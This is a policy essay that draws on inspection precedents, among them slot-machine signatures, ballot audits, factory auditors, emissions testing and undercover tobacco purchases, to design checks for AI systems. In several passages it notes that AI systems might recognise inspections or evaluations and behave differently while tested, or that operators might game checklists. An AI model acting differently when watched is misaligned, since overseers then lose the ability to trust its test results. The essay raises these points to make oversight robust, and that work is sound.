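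In a 2016 article for the trade magazine 24x7, clinical engineer Binseng Wang argues that hospitals should judge checks by what they find. He proposes treating each device as a "black box" and comparing maintenance schedules by how many preventable failures follow. Technicians assign each failure one of a few cause codes, and the hospital changes its schedule if the codes show that a check is useless or comes too late. A hospital with 100 identical devices can collect enough data in a year, but one with a dozen would need several years or data from other hospitals.

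AI regulators could use the same method to improve a checklist. If no system has failed an item in 5,000 inspections, and no complaint has concerned it, inspectors could check it less often and spend the time on something else. Regulators would have to be careful with items that work as deterrents. For example, systems might never fail a check for secret test-recognition rules because providers know inspectors look for them.

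A reader of Wang's article pointed out that a department that records only "pass" can't see a reading creeping toward its limit. Wang replied that modern digital electronics seldom drift gradually, so recording every reading isn't worthwhile. For AI, though, recording the number of errors takes almost no effort. A chatbot that makes 4 errors one year, 8 the next and 13 the year after would pass each time under a limit of 15, but the rise would be worth a specialist's attention.

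Counting completed inspections can make a program look better than it is. In 2016, US health officials rejected a standard that would have let hospitals complete 90 percent of scheduled maintenance on lower-risk equipment, and required 100 percent. Wang (2017) thought this was almost impossible, because pumps and monitors move around the hospital and patients are using them. Under the accreditation rules, staff could count a check as completed if they repeatedly looked for the device and told its department that it was missing. Wang warned that hospitals could abuse this rule, and that unnecessary servicing takes equipment out of use and occasionally breaks it.

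More checks wouldn't prevent most accidents with medical equipment. In another article, Wang writes that most patient incidents involving this equipment come from poor design for human use and inadequate training, and fewer from missed maintenance. A scheduled check of a working infusion pump won't stop a nurse from misreading its display. Similarly, an AI tool can pass every test and still cause harm because doctors misunderstand its score.

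### Planned changes to AI medical devices

A yearly check suits an infusion pump better than an AI system whose maker wants to retrain it every few months. Since 2022, US law has addressed part of this problem by allowing the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The maker can then carry out the planned changes without a new application. Under the FDA's final guidance for AI, issued in December 2024, the plan should include a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

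For example, the maker of a system that looks for fractures might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The protocol could require each new version to find at least 95 percent of the fractures in a test set that the maker doesn't use for training. If a version found only 93 percent, the maker could not release it under the plan. Adding tumor detection would be outside the plan and normally need a new review.

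With such a plan, a non-specialist inspector could list the versions released since the last visit and check that each has a dated test result above the limit and that its changes are of a kind the plan allows. The inspector couldn't judge whether the test set was any good, but specialists would have done that before approving the plan.

The plan controls changes the maker intends, so it doesn't detect input drift. Makers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, but a gradual loss of accuracy may never produce a report that anyone connects to the AI. In September 2025, the FDA was still asking the public how best to measure the performance of AI devices in use and detect changes in it. AI medical devices in general have no equivalent of the yearly mammography inspection.

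### Signatures of gaming machines

Slot machines are the closest precedent for an identity check on software. Before a casino may use a game, a laboratory examines its program and records its signature, a hash like the one in hardware attestation. A field inspector later opens the machine and checks the seals. Depending on the machine, the inspector puts its memory chip into a reader or connects a device that starts a verification routine, then compares the signature with the one on the approved list.

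Someone who knows nothing about programming can compare signatures reliably. Changing one character of the program changes the signature, so the inspector doesn't need statistics or a tolerance. The result also doesn't depend on how the game behaves during the visit, so a program that detects inspectors can't pass by running fairly only while they are there.

This check is weak if the machine calculates its own signature, because a rigged program could display the right answer. To prevent the machine from using a stored answer, the inspector's device can send a new random number that the machine has to include in the calculation. A rigged machine could still pass by keeping a full copy of the approved program and calculating the signature from that. Reading the chip with outside equipment avoids this problem, but inspectors can't remove a chip from an AI provider's data center, so they would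 have to rely on attestation.

Someone can also tamper with the outside equipment. Ronald Harris tested gaming machine software for the Nevada Gaming Control Board. According to accounts of the case, in the early 1990s he altered the board's testing equipment so that it planted a hidden instruction in slot machines as inspectors checked them. The machines then paid out when someone inserted coins in a particular sequence. The inspectors had no reason to suspect anything, since they had followed the procedure and the machines had passed.

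The scheme ended in 1995, after an accomplice won $100,000 at keno in an Atlantic City casino. Harris had written a program to predict the numbers. The signature checks had not exposed him, but the casino's staff became suspicious of the winner, and the investigation led to Harris, who later went to prison.

Fuel inspectors are partly protected against this because a laboratory calibrates their test measures. An AI inspectorate could similarly have a separate team run the trial on a stored system with known faults, and compare the testing tool's own signature with an approved copy. Nobody should be able to change both the tool and the list of approved signatures.

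Checking that a signature matches also does not detect faults in the approved program. In 2014, a casino in St. Louis noticed that several older slot machines had paid out more than they took in, although nobody had won a large jackpot. A group of players had learned to predict the machines' supposedly random results. The software was the approved version, and the casino discovered the problem by comparing actual payouts with expected ones.

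### Voting machines and ballot audits

Before an election, US officials test voting machines by scanning a stack of marked ballots whose totals they know and comparing the machine's count with those totals. This catches many accidental errors, such as a ballot layout that assigns one candidate's votes to another. But malicious software could check the date and count correctly until election day.

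An audit of paper ballots avoids this weakness by checking the result instead of the machine. After the scanners report their counts, officials draw ballots at random and compare each one with the machine's record of it. If they find too many differences, they draw more ballots, and if necessary they count everything by hand. This is called a risk-limiting audit because it limits the chance that a wrong outcome will go uncorrected. Colorado held the first statewide audits of this kind in 2017.

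The arithmetic is close to the rule of three. Suppose one of two candidates reportedly won by 10 percentage points. Misreading a ballot for one candidate as a vote for the other changes the gap by two votes, so the reported winner can have lost only if the machines misread at least 5 percent of the ballots. If they did, the chance of drawing n ballots without finding a misread one is at most 0.95ⁿ, which falls below 5 percent at n = 59. Fifty-nine matching ballots are enough whether the election had 10,000 voters or 10 million. A 1-point margin requires about 600.

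The officials don't need to know anything about the software. Computer scientists Ronald Rivest and John Wack called a voting system "software-independent" if an undetected change or error in its software can't cause an undetectable change in the outcome. The audit depends on paper ballots that voters have marked or checked themselves and that officials have kept safe. The machine's records must also be final before anyone draws the sample, or someone could correct only the records that the auditors will examine.

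The same kind of audit is possible for an AI decision if a person can work out the right answer from a record the AI didn't produce.

| Use of AI | Independent record | Can a clerk check the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Approving expense claims | Receipts and the written policy | Yes, in most cases |
| Transcribing interviews | The recordings | Yes |
| Assigning billing codes to treatments | The patient's chart | Only with training in the codes |
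| Reading scans for cancer | Later tests | Partly, and only after a delay |
| Rejecting job applicants | The application | No, because nobody learns how they would have done |
| Giving advice in conversation | Often none | Rarely |

If a company used AI to decide 20,000 expense claims, a clerk could draw 300 and decide them again from the receipts without seeing the AI's decisions. If all 300 matched, the AI probably got no more than about 1 percent of all the decisions wrong. The company couldn't have gamed this check by recognizing the inspector, because the AI would have made its decisions before the clerk chose which to check. The sample would also come from current claims, so it would reflect changes in the kinds of claims submitted as well as changes to the system.

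The comparison with elections has one important limit. A few hundred misread ballots do no harm if the right candidate still wins, but a wrongly refused claim harms the person who made it. An AI audit therefore needs an acceptable error rate, not just evidence that the overall result is right. At low error rates, the required sample soon becomes too large for a clerk to check. The record used for comparison must also be independent of the AI. If the AI writes a summary of each phone call and then decides the case from it, comparing the decision with the summary would miss anything the AI misheard.

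### Security certificates for software companies

Companies that store other people's data often have to show customers a security certificate or report. Under the international standard ISO 27001, a certificate usually lasts three years, with a smaller audit every year. A SOC 2 report, common in the US, contains an accounting firm's opinion on a company's security controls. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report covers how they worked over several months. Companies that handle payment cards may also need an approved vendor to run a software scan of their internet-facing systems for known weaknesses every quarter.

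Much of this work resembles a non-specialist inspection. An auditor might pick 25 employees who left during the year and check that the company closed their accounts within a day. But the auditor is checking against the company's own written control, so a company can pass by following a weak one. Card security is stricter because the card industry writes the requirements and the scan has a fixed threshold for failure. Still, a company that fails can fix the listed weaknesses and scan again, and the company helps decide which of its systems the scan covers.

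There is little good evidence that certified companies are safer. The retailer Target passed a card-security assessment in September 2013, and thieves began stealing about 40 million card numbers from it that November. One case doesn't show that the assessments are useless, since they may have prevented other thefts. Visa's risk chief, Ellen Richey, argued in 2009 that no breached company had yet been found compliant at the time of its breach. Her claim is weaker evidence than it seems, because investigators search much harder for lapses after a theft than assessors do beforehand, and nearly every large company has some.

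Certificates can attract untrustworthy companies. Economist Benjamin Edelman used a separate database of unsafe sites to compare websites that had a TRUSTe privacy certificate with sites that didn't. The certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy. This was probably because dubious sites had more to gain from looking respectable and the checks were too weak to keep them out, rather than because certification made sites worse. A voluntary AI certificate with an easy test could have the same effect.

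In 2019, Sazzadur Rahaman and colleagues tested the quarterly card scans. They built an online shop with 35 weaknesses that they could switch on and off, then paid several approved vendors to scan it. Because they knew which weaknesses the shop had, they could count what each scanner missed, just as inspectors use a phantom to test a mammography machine. None of the six scanners they tested fully followed the industry's guidelines, and some shops with serious weaknesses could still get a certificate. The researchers also scanned 1,203 real shopping sites with their own tool and found that 86 percent had at least one violation that should have made them fail.

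## Studies of inspectors and of undercover test purchases

Online shops pay the vendors that scan them for card-security weaknesses, so a vendor that fails too many shops may lose customers. Factory auditors and vehicle testing stations often have the same conflict of interest, and economists have measured how much it distorts their results. Honest inspectors also make mistakes when they are tired or read a rule differently from their colleagues, and undercover testers can get misleading results if they don't behave like real customers.

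### Factory auditors in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Since 1996, highly polluting factories there have had to submit a yearly audit. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and fills in a standard report.

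The factory chose and paid the auditor. Auditors needed relevant degrees, had to renew their certification every two years, and could lose it for a false report. Even so, some auditors had probably not taken the required measurements, since these cost around 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant and factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit.

The experiment covered 473 factories. Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned about half of them to a new scheme with four parts:

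- The researchers chose the auditor at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a common pool.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

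Near the end, the colleges also took readings at factories that still chose their own auditors. They found 56 percent of readings within the legal limits, but the auditors had reported another 29 percent as compliant. Many of the false readings were only just under the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. The pattern was especially clear for soot and other particles in the air.

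| Particle readings between 75 and 100 percent of the limit | Factory chose the auditor | New scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Reported by auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Found by the colleges | 19% | 14% |

The new scheme reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution under the new one, so hiring better auditors doesn't fully explain the improvement.

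Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly in water. Capping a few extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine. But the share of readings within the limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The dirtiest factories made most of the reductions. They also had the most to fear, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution was above ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases where it was below one and a half times the limit.

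The experiment shows the effect of the whole package but not the separate effects of random assignment, central payment and repeat visits, because the same factories got all three. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which is some separate evidence for the bonus, but that comparison wasn't randomized, and the researchers also reallocated auditors at the start of the year. Higher pay alone would probably have done little, since auditors could have kept the money without changing how they reported.

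An AI regulator could adopt all of these measures by assigning inspectors, paying them from a common fund and having someone else repeat some of the inspections. If an inspector falsified ten reports and each inspection had a 20 percent chance of being repeated, the chance of at least one repeat would be 89 percent. The second inspector would have to send new queries, because marking the saved answers again wouldn't reveal that the first inspector had invented them. A ban on tying payment to the findings, like the one in Illinois, wouldn't be enough, because an auditor who wants to be rehired next year still has a reason to be lenient.

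Regulators could also look for results that cluster at or just below the limit. If the limit is 15 errors, and many operators make 14 or 15 but almost none make 16 or 17, someone may be adjusting the results.

### Testing stations that compete for customers

In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analyzed 28 million emissions tests at 11,423 stations in New York State from 2007 to 2010. Private businesses run the stations, and most also repair cars. The state fixes the price of a test, so a station can't attract customers by charging less, but it can attract them by passing their cars. Owners whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return to the same station the next year.

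Bennett and colleagues counted each station's rivals within 0.2 miles and compared pass rates, adjusting for each car's make, model, age, mileage and other factors. One more rival raised the pass rate by a little under 0.1 percentage points. Because only 7 percent of cars failed, this means that roughly one in 100 cars that should have failed passed instead.

Two comparisons suggest that competition caused the leniency, rather than some other difference between stations with many neighbors and stations with few. Stations that tested only their own organization's vehicles, such as police cars, didn't become more lenient when they had more neighbors. The effect was also concentrated in cars from 1996 to 2000, which were easier to pass dishonestly than newer cars. A mechanic can erase a car's fault codes just before the test, but this also resets indicators that show whether the car has been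 driven far enough since then to check itself. The rules allowed two unset indicators on the older cars and only one on newer ones. An additional rival raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on the newer ones.

Inspectors can therefore use an allowance for incomplete results to cheat. Suppose an AI system passes if it gives at most 15 wrong answers, and the inspector may discard up to 30 of 300 answers because of technical problems. A system that gives 45 wrong answers could pass if the inspector blamed 30 of them on a bad connection. It would be safer for software to repeat any query that gets no answer and count a second missing answer as a failure.

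New stations responded to competition about four times as strongly as established ones, presumably because they still had to win customers. The same pressure may apply to AI inspection firms, all of which will be new when inspections begin.

### Bribery in Mexico City

Some vehicle testing stations sell passing results. *Environmental Regulations and Corruption* (Oliva, 2015) estimates that 9.6 percent of car owners in Mexico City paid $20 to get around the emissions test. An earlier version (Oliva, 2012) describes the method, which uses records for 1.6 million vehicles tested at 80 centers in 2003.

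The equipment sent emissions readings straight to the computer, so technicians couldn't type them in, but they did type in the car's details. A bribed technician could therefore test a clean "donor car" twice and record the second result under a dirty car's registration.

Two readings from one car tend to be more alike than readings from two different cars. Oliva checked whether each car's readings predicted those of the next car in the same lane, after adjusting for the cars' characteristics, the time and the equipment. They did at 63 of the 80 centers, when about four would be expected by chance. This test identified centers that cheated but not the owners who paid bribes. To estimate how many owners paid, Oliva used the centers with little sign of cheating to work out how often each kind of car should pass, then inferred the amount of bribery from the excess passes, using a model of owners'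 decisions about bribes and retests. The estimate depends on that model, but it is probably too low, because some dirty cars may also have passed dishonestly at the centers with little sign of cheating.

Undercover reporters had found much the same in 2002, when they took a car with excessive emissions to seven randomly chosen centers and got a certificate at six of them for a tip of $5 to $40. The government already checked the equipment without warning and required cameras whose video the public could watch. In 2016 it was still announcing new measures against corruption at the centers, according to *Mexico cracks down on capital's car pollution*.

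Owners could also pass a borderline car without a bribe by retesting it until it passed, since retests were unlimited and every second test was free. Oliva estimates that ending the cheating and making retests more expensive would together have cut emissions by 3,708 tons, at a high cost to car owners.

An AI inspector could cheat in the same way by testing a good system and recording the answers under another operator's name. A regulator could check for this by comparing saved answers from different inspections. Products that use the same model may give similar answers, but 300 word-for-word matches would be hard to explain without copying.

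### Fatigue and disagreement

Even inspectors who take no bribes are inconsistent. Ibanez and Toffel (2017), in *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, studied thousands of food-safety inspections and found that inspectors cited about 3 percent fewer violations with each successive visit in a day. At that rate, the fifth restaurant of the day gets about 12 percent fewer citations than it would have as the first. Inspectors also cited about 5 percent fewer violations when a visit was likely to make them finish late. Further analysis showed that the decline wasn't due to inspectors leaving the cleaner places until last.

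Each additional violation at the previous restaurant also raised the number cited at the next one by 1.5 percent. The published version of the study, *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, reports the same pattern. These effects are small, but they could decide the outcome for a restaurant close to the limit.

Differences between inspectors seem to be larger. *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* (Ho and Elias, 2019) describes an experiment in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle. Half the food inspectors, chosen at random, spent one day a week for four months visiting restaurants with a colleague. The two inspectors scored each restaurant independently and then compared results. In 60 percent of inspections, they cited major items differently, even though they saw the same conditions and agreed about the risks.

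The inspectors could have agreed on most items and still produced that figure. If two inspectors agreed on each item of a 45-item checklist 98 percent of the time, they would still differ on at least one item in 60 percent of visits. But a single item can decide whether a restaurant passes.

The county wrote clearer standards for common violations that inspectors scored inconsistently. The joint visits themselves also had an effect. *Does Peer Review Work?* (Ho, 2017) analyzed more than 28,000 inspections carried out separately and found that the program increased the number of violations detected by 17 to 19 percent. Differences between inspectors also appeared to shrink. Inspectors may have found more violations partly because they became stricter rather than more accurate, but greater consistency is useful in either case.

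### How much judgment a checklist should leave

The King County inspectors agreed about the risks but not about the citations, so their difficulty was probably in applying the rules. Inspectors using an AI checklist should therefore record facts, and a written rule should be used to decide whether those facts mean a pass or a fail. "Did the answer give the 30-day deadline?" is a better item than "Was the answer misleading?" Inspectors also have to follow the procedure, whereas the New York City agency did not use its workbook.

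Some items will still need judgment. Two inspectors can mark the same saved answers separately, which is much cheaper than sending both to a restaurant, and a specialist can settle the disagreements. The regulator should look specifically at how often they agree about failures, because overall agreement can be high by chance. Two inspectors who each pass 90 percent of answers at random will agree on 82 percent of them.

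Inspectors could also be allowed to refer anything odd to a specialist, as long as the referral doesn't change the inspection result. They could then act on a suspicion without failing the operator for it.

### Teenagers who try to buy cigarettes

Undercover purchases by minors are the closest precedent for testing an AI system's behavior with a script. The Synar Amendment, a 1992 US law, requires every state to make unannounced visits to a random sample of tobacco sellers each year. A state can lose part of a federal grant for preventing and treating addiction if more than 20 percent of those sellers sell to underage buyers. The FDA runs separate undercover checks and can warn or fine sellers that fail them.

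In a typical check, a teenager asks for cigarettes in a store while an adult supervises. The teenager is not allowed to lie about their age or show false identification. In some states they complete the purchase, and in others they leave before paying. They record whether the clerk asked for their age or identification and whether the clerk agreed to sell. The teenager needs only brief training because these observations require almost no interpretation.

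Clerks refused about 60 percent of these underage purchase attempts in 1997 and about 90 percent in 2013. States must estimate the violation rate across their stores to within 3 percentage points, which takes about 270 visits when the rate is near 10 percent. The surveys provide little information about any one store, because a store that sells to one underage buyer in ten will pass a single visit 90 percent of the time. An AI regulator could likewise send one message to each of 270 chatbots to estimate how common a fault is, but it could not certify any of them.

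The refusal rates are probably too high, because the teenage testers don't act like real underage smokers. In a 2001 study at 160 Massachusetts stores, Joseph DiFranza and colleagues compared inexperienced nonsmokers who followed the standard protocol with underage smokers who behaved as they normally would. The odds of a sale were 5.7 times as high for the smokers. If clerks sold to 10 percent of the standard testers, that ratio would mean they sold to about 39 percent of the smokers. The estimate is very imprecise, with a 95 percent interval for the ratio of 1.5 to 22, which corresponds to sales to between 14 and 71 percent of the smokers.

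Clerks were also much more likely to sell when the teenagers showed a genuine identity card, even though it proved they were too young. Presumably some clerks asked for the card and then didn't read the date of birth. A chatbot could also ask for a user's age and ignore the answer. The script should therefore continue after the chatbot asks for an age, with the tester replying "I'm 14" and asking again for whatever the chatbot is supposed to refuse.

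Hope Landrine and Elizabeth Klonoff found in 2003 that stores were more willing to sell to teenagers who had already visited several times than to strangers. For a chatbot, an account with weeks of ordinary conversations is like a familiar customer. A tester who opens a new account and immediately asks a forbidden question in perfect grammar is like a stranger, so the test may miss how the chatbot would respond to a familiar user. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, may make this problem worse.

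Better test results don't necessarily mean that a law is achieving its aim. In a controlled study published in 1997, Nancy Rigotti and colleagues followed six Massachusetts communities for two years. By the end, 82 percent of stores complied where officials enforced the law with regular checks, compared with 45 percent in the other communities. Yet teenagers in the communities with enforcement reported only a small drop in their ability to buy tobacco, and no fewer of them smoked. The testers' behavior may explain part of this, but a teenager also needs only one store that will sell, just as a child looking for a chatbot without safeguards needs to find only one.

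### Using software instead of an inspector

Some of these problems disappear when software sends the questions and marks the answers. Fatigue and the wish to finish work don't affect it, and neither do the previous operator's results if it marks every answer in a fresh session. Two copies applying the same fixed rule will also agree, but their agreement is less reassuring than agreement between two people, because both copies will make the same mistake if the rule is wrong. Someone still has to compare a sample of the results with human judgments.

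The conflict of interest remains when software does the grading, because an operator that can choose its inspection firm can choose the one with the most lenient grader. People also decide which technical problems excuse a missing answer and whether an operator may try again. The regulator should therefore make or approve these choices, and pay for the inspection, whether a person or a program carries it out.

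It also matters who sees the result. When King County required restaurants to display their ratings, inspectors cited fewer critical violations, although independent observers found no appreciable change in risky food handling. Ho and Elias conclude that the ratings made inspectors less strict. A program that scores a chatbot wouldn't become less strict because customers will see the score, but the people who choose its pass mark might set it lower for that reason. The program should send its results and the full transcripts to the regulator and the operator at the same time, so that nobody can withhold a failing result.

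Acting like a real customer may be harder for software than for a teenager. A program that sends 300 unrelated questions in ten minutes doesn't resemble any customer, but it can spread them over several weeks and many accounts at little extra cost, and make the same spelling mistakes as real users.

Regulators can also test the inspectors undercover. Bennett and colleagues report that when officials in Salt Lake City secretly checked emissions stations in 2001, nearly 10 percent openly tested one car in place of another. An AI regulator could set up a small company with a chatbot that has known faults, order an inspection and see whether the chatbot passes.
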